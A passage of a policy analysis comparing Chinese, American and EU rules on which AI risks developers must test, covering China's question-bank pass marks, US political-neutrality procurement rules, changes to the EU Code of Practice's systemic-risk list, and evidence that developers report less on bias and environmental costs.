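| Violation of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violation of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's privacy, reputation or health |
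| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

China's list puts political control first, but much of it is similar to NIST's Generative AI Profile. China also tells developers to test for discrimination between groups. This is the older meaning of "bias", which the White House has been removing from its own guidance.

Developers must build three banks of questions. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The second bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. The third bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and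 culture. Testers again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

The third test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. Because the model must discuss the political system in an acceptable way, developers have a reason to train it on approved answers, which are harder for users to recognise as censorship than refusals are.

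TC260's method later became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it will struggle to pass the compulsory assessment. An American company might similarly follow the AI RMF to qualify for a state's safe harbour, but it has far less at stake.

The evidence on compliance is consistent with these incentives, but it comes from the models' answers, not the companies' assessment files. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek gave more template answers with successive releases up to R1-0528, and that its models leaned further towards the state's position in Chinese than in other languages. The trend may not have lasted, since CAISI found the later V3.1 less censored than R1-0528. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), tested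 models from ten companies with links to China. It describes subtle guidance on religion, culture and other subjects that extends well beyond the censorship of well-known sensitive topics.

Some models still refuse political questions. IANS's *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek R1 refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. Under the standard's pass marks, that rate would be too low for questions like those in the second bank and far too high for questions like those in the third.

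Compliance is also uneven. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which rated answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main areas of abuse. The standard applies to services for the public in China, so Z.ai may have put less effort into the model's English answers. Kimi K2 Thinking's scores of 26% in Chinese and 7% in English fit that explanation, though the language of the training data could produce a similar gap.

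### How far the comparison goes

Under both governments' rules, a company may have to document the political content of a model's answers. The rules are otherwise very different.

| | American procurement rules | Chinese content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | LLMs that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Legal force | Binding on agencies, and on vendors by contract | A recommended standard that supports binding rules |
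| Evidence | Documents, with bias tests if an agency asks | An assessment with three question banks |
| Pass mark | None | At least 90% acceptable, at least 95% refused, at most 5% refused |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | No permission to launch, or suspension of the service |
| Demand | No deliberate partisan judgments unless disclosed | Conformity with official values |

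An American developer that rejects the neutrality rules loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else. A developer can even keep its federal contracts while giving its model a political viewpoint, provided users can easily find out about that viewpoint. A Chinese developer has neither option, and a model that criticised the party's right to govern would be unacceptable even if the developer disclosed this openly.

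China's criteria are more precise, however. A developer in Beijing can read the list of risks and the pass marks, even though the questions vary from company to company. Vought gave American vendors no score to aim for and no definition of ideological dogma. This leaves room for different approaches, as Trump's order intended, but it also lets an official threaten to end a contract over answers he dislikes. A company that can't predict what will offend the government may avoid more subjects than the rules require.

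### Whether anyone can measure neutrality

Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. To call a model neutral, a tester needs a neutral point, which could be the midpoint between the two main parties, average public opinion or the view of experts. These can be far apart. The midpoint also moves whenever a party changes its policies, so the same answer could be neutral one year and biased the next.

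Hall asks users whether an answer seems slanted. The advantage is that neither the developer nor the government decides. But people can perceive bias in an accurate answer because they dislike it. A developer that trained its model to satisfy them would be measuring popularity and might make the model less truthful.

Truth and balance can conflict in Anthropic's test too. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that human emissions are warming the climate, and its pair asks for evidence that they aren't. An honest model would give much stronger evidence for the first, and a grader looking for similarly strong evidence in both answers would mark it down. The model would be truth-seeking under the American rules, but an official who regards the human contribution to climate change as an open question, as Clark did in his guidance on the social cost of carbon, might call it ideological.

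Agreement between graders doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5 and Claude learned from much of the same public text, so they could share a slant and agree on a wrong answer. The 92% agreement shows that the test is repeatable, which helps in tracking changes from one model to the next, but it is weaker evidence that the test measures neutrality.

Unequal treatment is easier to measure than neutrality because the test doesn't require a definition of the political centre. If a model writes 95 of 100 requested campaign speeches for Democratic candidates and only 70 of 100 for Republicans, it has a 25-point gap. Each party's requests serve as the control for the other's. Someone still has to write matching requests, and pairing a moderate tax proposal from one party with an extreme one from the other would not be a fair comparison. If the developer publishes the pairs, critics can inspect and dispute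 them.

The paired method works best where the user asks for advocacy, because a speechwriter's job is the same for either party. On questions of fact, a tester should check the answers against the evidence and accept that it will sometimes favor one side. Vought's guidance allows both kinds of test, since it mentions prompt pairs and benchmarks for honesty and accuracy. An agency that asked for a single neutrality score would combine the two, and a vendor could raise that score by making its model less accurate.

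## The European Code of Practice and its list of systemic risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, includes a list of AI risks. The list went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025, so outsiders can see what changed and when. The experts who wrote the Code made large-scale discrimination optional in March 2025. They kept harmful manipulation on the required list, even though Microsoft asked them to remove it. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped tracking persuasion as a major risk, so manipulation is a good test of whether such a list changes what developers measure.

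### What the Act requires

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to their high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

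Developers of these models must evaluate them, partly by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act has no fixed list of systemic risks, but its introductory recitals mention several, including harmful bias and discrimination.

The Code includes a list of systemic risks. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it offers weaker protection than the safe harbours in Colorado and Texas. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, in some other way.

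Each risk on the required list creates a lot of work for signatories, who have to describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide what level would be unacceptable. The final text suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and signatories generally have to bring in outside evaluators.

### Four versions of the list

The drafting was led by chairs whom the AI Office chose for their expertise and independence. They received 427 submissions before the first draft and 354 responses to it. The table tracks the main risks across versions.

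| Risk | Nov. 2024 | Dec. 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
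| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The meaning of "optional" changed with each draft. The November draft let developers add further risks if they chose. The December draft committed them to considering a second list, which included privacy. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), explains that under the March draft a developer would select an optional risk only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

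The final text restored some of what had been lost. Signatories must compile a list of possible systemic risks under five headings, including fundamental rights. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, but can still exclude it at the next stage.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model rates women's job applications lower than men's. The December draft would have required the developer to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and test for it. Under the final text, the developer lists discrimination as a candidate and then considers whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model from 2022 shows the same bias, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities and do no further work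 on it under the Code.

Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition also changed. The November version covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation, loss of trust in the media, and the oversimplification of knowledge. By December the chairs had cut these examples and concentrated on election interference and coordinated campaigns. The final version covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in conversations with several turns. A developer could have addressed part of the November version by counting a model's false statements, but to address the final version it has to measure how far the model can change what people think or do.

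### Why discrimination became optional

The chairs had published their criteria in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (December 2024). Besides the legal definition, they considered how quickly a harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether the model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination was on the required list, so the chairs presumably thought it met these criteria well enough.

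However, they described manipulation as specific to high-impact capabilities and discrimination as a result of "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions capabilities but not tendencies. A strict reader could therefore keep manipulation and drop discrimination, as the chairs did in March.

They also argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection law and its rules for large online platforms.

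CDT replied that each of these laws leaves a gap. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds a hiring tool, for example, but that company may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), from the child safety group 5Rights Foundation, made the more basic objection that the AI Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even if someone else must assess it too.

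CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against people who used it. If that pattern holds, some discrimination gets worse as models improve, and a strict reading of the Act should include it. The research covers only one dialect, so it doesn't show that bias in general grows with capability.

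The chairs' legal reading was reasonable, since the words "specific to" are in the Act. Their argument about other laws was weaker, because it applied equally to risks they kept. For instance, planning a chemical attack is already a crime, and the Act itself bans some manipulative AI systems.

Experts also disagreed about which risks to include. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, treated harmful bias and discrimination as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, damage to critical sectors and harm to democracy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) later chose the same scope as the Code for the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They limited it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias and privacy, which the first edition had covered, but kept a chapter on manipulation. They said they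 had consulted widely and wanted to complement a United Nations panel that covers the broader subjects. This suggests that some experts prefer the narrower scope on its merits, but it isn't independent support for the Code, because Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and one of the Code's working groups.

### Who asked for what

Developers had the most leverage, because a voluntary code is little use if nobody signs it. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in March 2025 that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. The Commission had some leverage too, because it could impose common rules if the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or proved inadequate. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had focused mainly on streamlining and simplifying the text, and they dropped the performance indicators attached to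 many of the commitments. A shorter list of required risks fits the aim of simplifying the text, but the chairs didn't say they had shortened it to win signatures.

Industry was still dissatisfied. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient, mainly because of its reporting duties. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the draft defined some risks without an established scientific consensus.

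Microsoft made the best-documented attempt to change the list. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the company asked the chairs to move harmful manipulation from the required list to an optional one. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

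Microsoft's technical reasons were that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities and that it was hard to measure in the model alone, because it depended heavily on the product around the model. Its legal reason was that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

The point about measurement is fair. A model in a plain chat window might change the minds of 10 people in 100. If an app gave the same model each user's voting history and let it message them daily, it might change 25. The final text at least partly addresses this by requiring signatories to test a model with tools and settings similar to those they expect people to use.

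The chairs had accepted much the same arguments about discrimination a month earlier, but they kept manipulation on the list, most likely because a model's power to persuade grows more obviously with its general ability. A large developer used its access to a national government and didn't get the change it wanted.

Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament pushed in the other direction. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that the effects would reach beyond developers' own tests, because outside evaluators would look only at the risks a developer had selected, and the developer could refuse to share information about other risks with companies that build on its model. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that assessing risks to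 fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary". They argued that legislators had never intended this. The critics did not get discrimination back on the required list, although the stronger wording on optional risks in July may have been a response to them.

The influence of governments is harder to trace. The chairs met representatives of member states, and the Commission held workshops for them, but the chairs did not attribute any of the December changes to a government when they explained them. The American administration opposed the Code openly. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in a speech in Paris in February 2025, the same month that Britain removed bias from its AI institute's remit. In April the US Mission to the EU objected to the draft in a letter to the Commission. The letter came too late to have caused the change in March, and there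 is no public evidence that Vance's earlier speech influenced the chairs.

The March change therefore meets only half the definition of a political revision. The chairs based it on a reading of the law rather than new technical evidence, but no elected official is known to have asked for it. The politicians who publicly intervened over discrimination wanted to keep it on the required list.

### What happened to tests of manipulation

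Developers would probably have tested for three of the four required risks without the Code. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already agreed on weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The Forum had not agreed on the fourth risk, manipulation.

Persuasion was once one of four risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs the company's tests for severe harm. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. It removed the category in April 2025, about a month after the third draft of the Code was published with manipulation on its required list. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's focus on severe harms, and that it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its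 tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code was published. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google had recently signed the Code, so the new requirement may have affected the timing, but the research had begun earlier.

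In their public reports, the companies have followed their own frameworks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, covered three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its system cards from early 2026 covered the same three. Google reported on manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and judged that neither model had reached the threshold.

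OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation whether or not it publishes the results. Signatories send their results to the AI Office in a separate report, and EU law protects the confidential information in it. A required list can therefore change what a company measures even if its public cards stay the same, so the cards alone can't establish that the Code had no effect on OpenAI.

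The Code also allows a developer to do less if a new model is no riskier than an older one that meets certain conditions. Models that were on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can qualify as the older model. Suppose a developer's 2024 model scores 40% on a good persuasion benchmark and its new model scores 39%. If the two models are also similar in other relevant ways, the developer can skip the outside evaluation for manipulation, but it couldn't if the new model scored 55%. The exemption saves effort where little has changed, but it treats the older model's risk as acceptable unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise. That is a generous assumption for manipulation, which few developers had measured well before 2025.

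Evidence from these two companies suggests the Code had a modest effect. It probably led to some private testing that OpenAI's own framework no longer required, and it gave Google another reason to continue work it had already started. The list may have had more influence on companies with less developed programmes. By November 2025, at least one developer had adopted the Code's four required risks as the main categories in its own framework.

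### Signatures and enforcement

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page by a participant in the drafting, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic among the companies that committed to sign. Microsoft therefore accepted a list of risks that still included manipulation. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

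Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still requires it to assess systemic risks, and it can't cite the Code's four required risks as an agreed starting point. If the AI Office asked why Meta had not tested a model for discrimination, the company would have to argue from the legal definition of systemic risk alone. Signatories are in a safer position, but the AI Office could still ask them the same question.

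The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

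The AI Office can also influence which risks signatories consider without revising the list. When signatories compile possible risks, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. If the AI Office published evidence that larger models discriminate more, signatories would find it harder to dismiss the risk of discrimination at the second stage. Officials could use the same power to draw attention to a risk for political reasons, though they would have to do so in writing, and signatories would still make the first assessment.

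The Act has changed since the chairs finished their work. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that amendments from the Digital Omnibus, the EU's simplification package, entered into force in July 2026. The best-known change postpones the rules that were due to apply that August to high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools.

The delay weakens the chairs' case for making discrimination optional, because the delayed rules were among the protections they had relied on. A model's developer can now conclude that bias against female applicants is not a systemic risk, while the company that builds a hiring tool on the model doesn't yet have to follow the Act's rules on checking its data for bias. Anti-discrimination law still protects the applicants, but they would usually have to discover the bias themselves before they could use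 that law.

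## What developers and auditors measured and reported as the frameworks changed

If a developer has tested a model for bias and published the result, a job applicant is less likely to have to uncover that bias alone. Developers publish less about bias than they did in 2022, and much less about environmental impact. The political changes of 2025 came too late to have caused most of either decline. Environmental reporting dropped again in early 2025, and that drop is the most likely to have had a political cause. Politics also came up when researchers asked people in the industry why developers report so little.

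### What would count as evidence

Many things change in AI within a few months, so a drop in reporting after a revision is only weak evidence that the revision caused it. The case would be much stronger if:

- the drop began after the revision, not before it
- the same companies that used to report on a risk stopped doing so
- reporting fell further where the revision applied than elsewhere
- the people who decide what to report gave the revision, or the politics behind it, as a reason

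Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. In March, NIST removed fairness from the skills it wanted in its consortium, and the drafters of the EU's Code made assessing discrimination risks optional. The White House ordered the deletions from the AI RMF on 23 July, but NIST still had version 1.0 on its website in August 2026, so developers had no shorter version to follow. Any effect of the AI RMF dispute on reports in 2025 therefore came through announcements and the political climate rather than new wording.

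Comparing places takes a little arithmetic. Suppose American developers' average score for reporting on bias falls from 1.0 to 0.6, while the average elsewhere falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Then

estimated effect = (0.6 − 1.0) − (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.2.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a new kind of model that is harder to test. It is still imperfect because large developers sell the same models worldwide, and a company in Paris may also want American federal customers.

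### How much developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues provide the fullest evidence in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025). They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored these on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

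The scores run from 0 to 3 and measure how much a developer disclosed, not how good its test was. A report with nothing on bias gets 0, and one that only warns of possible stereotypes gets 1. A percentage on a named benchmark gets 2, and a 3 requires enough detail about the method for a reader to understand the result. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

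Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors third parties because their papers were included only if they evaluated at least one of the seven subjects, while release reports that covered none were still included and scored zero on all seven. The quarterly figures for release reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, which tend to be fuller.

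Of the developers' 186 release reports, 125 had nothing on bias, 109 had nothing on environmental costs and 171 had nothing on labour. Outsiders partly made up for this on bias, with 465 evaluations in the data, but they produced none on labour. They also can't work out how much electricity a training run used unless the developer discloses something about the run. If political pressure makes developers say less, the public therefore loses more information about environmental costs than about bias.

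### Bias and environmental costs by quarter

The table gives the average scores for release reports since 2022.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2022 Q2 | 5 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2022 Q4 | 7 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 2023 Q1 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2023 Q2 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2023 Q4 | 11 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
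| 2024 Q1 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 2024 Q2 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2025 Q1 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

Reuel and colleagues write that environmental reporting decreased significantly after the third quarter of 2023. But most of the decline had already happened by then, with their quarterly average falling from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later. In either case, the decline began more than a year before Trump returned to office.

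Apart from the first quarter of 2022, when only one model came out, bias reporting was lowest in the third quarter of 2024, under Biden. NIST published the Generative AI Profile that quarter, with harmful bias among its twelve risks, so adding a risk to an official list evidently didn't immediately increase reporting. The average score was low again in the second quarter of 2025, at 0.32, then jumped to 1.09 in the quarter of the White House's order to NIST. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so one model moving from 0 to 3 would change the average by 0.27.

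Combining the quarters into years, weighted by the number of models, removes some of this noise. Adding two subjects that the White House did not tell NIST to remove also helps.

| Year | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | Financial costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
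| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Between 2024 and 2025, bias reporting hardly changed, while reporting on sensitive content fell by about 15%. These figures give no sign that developers cut back on bias reporting in particular. The quarterly jump in bias scores in late 2025 most likely occurred because the developers that released models that quarter wrote fuller reports, not because attitudes to bias had changed. Scores for sensitive content rose at the same time, from 0.55 to 1.36.

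Environmental costs followed a different pattern. The average score fell by nearly two-thirds in 2025, and the drop came in the first quarter, when Trump took office. Part of the drop may be unrelated to climate politics. Developers could score 1 on this subject for naming their chips or the length of the training run, because a reader can use those details to estimate energy use. A company that started hiding its hardware from competitors would lose that point, but it would also lose a point on financial costs, which have a similar rule, and that score fell by only about a third. Something else therefore seems to have lowered environmental reporting. Politics is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because the point totals are small. The 14 models from early 2025 scored three points in total, and the 19 models from late 2024 scored 15.

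### Comparing companies and countries

The average for environmental costs would fall if universities released fewer models, even if no company changed its behaviour, because universities' release reports averaged 1.50 and companies' averaged 0.59. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its latest release mentioned them only vaguely. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

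This is better evidence that companies changed, but it doesn't establish why. Between the releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta's competitors, products and lawsuits changed a great deal, as did the government.

American developers averaged 1.09 on bias and 0.86 on environmental costs, French developers 0.47 and 0.37, and Chinese developers 0.25 and 0.23. These averages combine all the years, so they can't show whether American reporting fell further than reporting elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues have published the scores with each model's year and region, so anyone could compare the changes by country, although some countries have very few models.

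The Chinese figure shows that public reports can be a poor guide to private testing. China's content rules cover discrimination, so some Chinese developers probably gave the authorities bias results that they left out of their release reports. An American company could likewise keep testing for bias after it stops publishing the scores.

### What people in the industry said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, soon after the White House's order. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society group. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said the company considered bias "to a reasonable extent" but not as a priority. "Given the current political climate", this person added, "it's something we downplay".

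The employee's remark is the most direct evidence of a political effect. It also suggests that the company still does some testing, so the effect may be mainly on what the company says in public and how much effort it puts into testing. One employee's remark can't explain an industry-wide trend, particularly one that started earlier.

Another interviewee, who develops tests at a company and is based in Canada, called the environment "a touchy subject". Companies don't want to look bad, this person said, "so they just don't report anything". The remark could refer to politics, but a company might be just as worried about customers who dislike its electricity use, and deleting climate change from a framework would make no difference to them.

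The interviewers showed people charts of the declining scores before asking them to explain the decline. Someone who had never noticed it could still offer a plausible reason, so the answers are weaker evidence than spontaneous complaints would have been, but they still help in understanding incentives. The American who mentioned the political climate also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that is right, deleting a risk from a voluntary framework would matter most when a customer or a law required developers to follow the framework.

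### Evidence from other reports

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing information about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overall fall is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because both the items and the companies in the index changed. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some items stricter.

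AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Meta estimated emissions of 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4, and IBM and Writer disclosed their energy and water use. All three are American, so the political climate didn't prevent them from disclosing. Most of the information dates from May and June 2025, before the order to NIST, though companies could still add to it in August and September.

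Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU's Code scored slightly higher than other companies. The final text appeared only in July 2025, so the Code can't explain much of the difference. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that nearly all developers of leading models publish results on ability benchmarks, but they rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and safety. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the report's table with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. Most models had no fairness results. Their developers may have run fairness tests of their own, but that makes it hard to compare models, and Stanford HAI notes that there is no standard data for tracking fairness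 over time.

In early 2026, OpenAI and Google were still reporting on severe risks under their own frameworks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers published agent-specific system cards for just four of 30 leading agents.

Smaller developers still mention bias. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and safety, while academic researchers focused more on wider effects on society. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that corporate reports also cover bias, along with privacy, liability and security, but that the substance varies greatly between companies. Neither source tracks the same companies before and after the political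 changes. Counting the risks that companies list can also overstate how much they measure, since a company can list bias as a risk without having measured it.

### What auditors kept

Auditors have less reason than developers to hide a bad result, and they can keep a category that a government has dropped. The auditing firm Eticas did this in version 3.0.0 of its taxonomy, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues described in July 2026, a year after the order to NIST. Bias and environmental impact are separate categories among its ten main ones. The ten categories contain 70 narrower risks, which the firm has matched to 18 outside frameworks, including NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU AI Act. Eticas can therefore justify a bias test by citing documents that the White House doesn't control.

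Eticas also records which version of its taxonomy each audit used. When it broadened and renamed its category for leaks of personal data, it kept the old label as a link to the new one. A client comparing audits from 2025 and 2026 can see whether a grade changed because the system changed or because the category did. Users of the AI RMF will need similar records if NIST publishes a revised version.

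Keeping a category doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it. Eticas decides the scope of each audit separately, so a client could receive a full security audit with no bias test. The firm says that clients and regulators want to know the worst thing it found and how bad it is, not the average result. For example, if a hiring tool had impact ratios of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.62 for three groups of applicants, the average would be 0.83. That is above the usual 0.80 warning line, so reporting only the average would hide the third group's low ratio from the client.

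Eticas's taxonomy is good evidence that an auditor can keep bias and environmental impact on its list, but Eticas is a single firm, so the taxonomy doesn't show what other auditors have done. The firm also keeps most of its severity thresholds private.

In Stanford HAI's 2025 survey data, 60% of respondents said the EU's data protection law influenced their responsible AI work, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named the AI RMF. Respondents could evidently name more than one. An auditor whose clients follow several of these documents can't drop a subject just because NIST does. The third of organisations that cite the AI RMF are most exposed to a change in its text, particularly if they follow nothing else.

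Auditors can also draw on many other sources. *AI Risk Mitigations*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists 2,206 proposed ways of reducing AI risks, drawn from 47 documents, about half of them published in 2025. The list doesn't show how many companies use these measures, but most of it would remain if NIST deleted some of its own guidance.

### Rival explanations

Competition explains the early decline in environmental reporting better than politics does. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, midway through the decline, and details of chips and training runs then became more valuable to rivals. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing power as a competitive advantage and hide it. They also found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, which can ask for documents before they buy, disclosed far more than those selling to consumers, although both groups operate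 under the same governments.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the largest developers. Interviewees complained about a lack of staff and the time needed to design new tests, and 48% of organisations in Stanford HAI's data named budgets as an obstacle to responsible AI. But a company that trains a leading model can afford to run a public bias benchmark and usually has some record of its electricity use. Cost probably matters more to non-profits and small firms.

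Some subjects are hard to measure. One academic interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. The 465 outside evaluations in the data show that this is too strong, though many of them may not predict harm well in a particular use. Environmental impact is also hard to measure, because emissions depend on where a data centre gets its power, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't even disclose the centre's postcode. But developers reported more about it in 2022, and measuring electricity has not become harder in principle. Difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for why developers stopped reporting on some subjects, though it is a good one for why they never reported much on others, such as labour and privacy.

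Legal exposure can discourage or encourage disclosure. A published bias score may help a rejected applicant sue, and Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. But *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that the SEC has repeatedly warned companies to give investors accurate information about AI risks. A company can satisfy the SEC with a paragraph in its annual report about possible discrimination, without publishing any test results. This may be one reason bias still appears often in corporate disclosures but rarely in benchmark tables.

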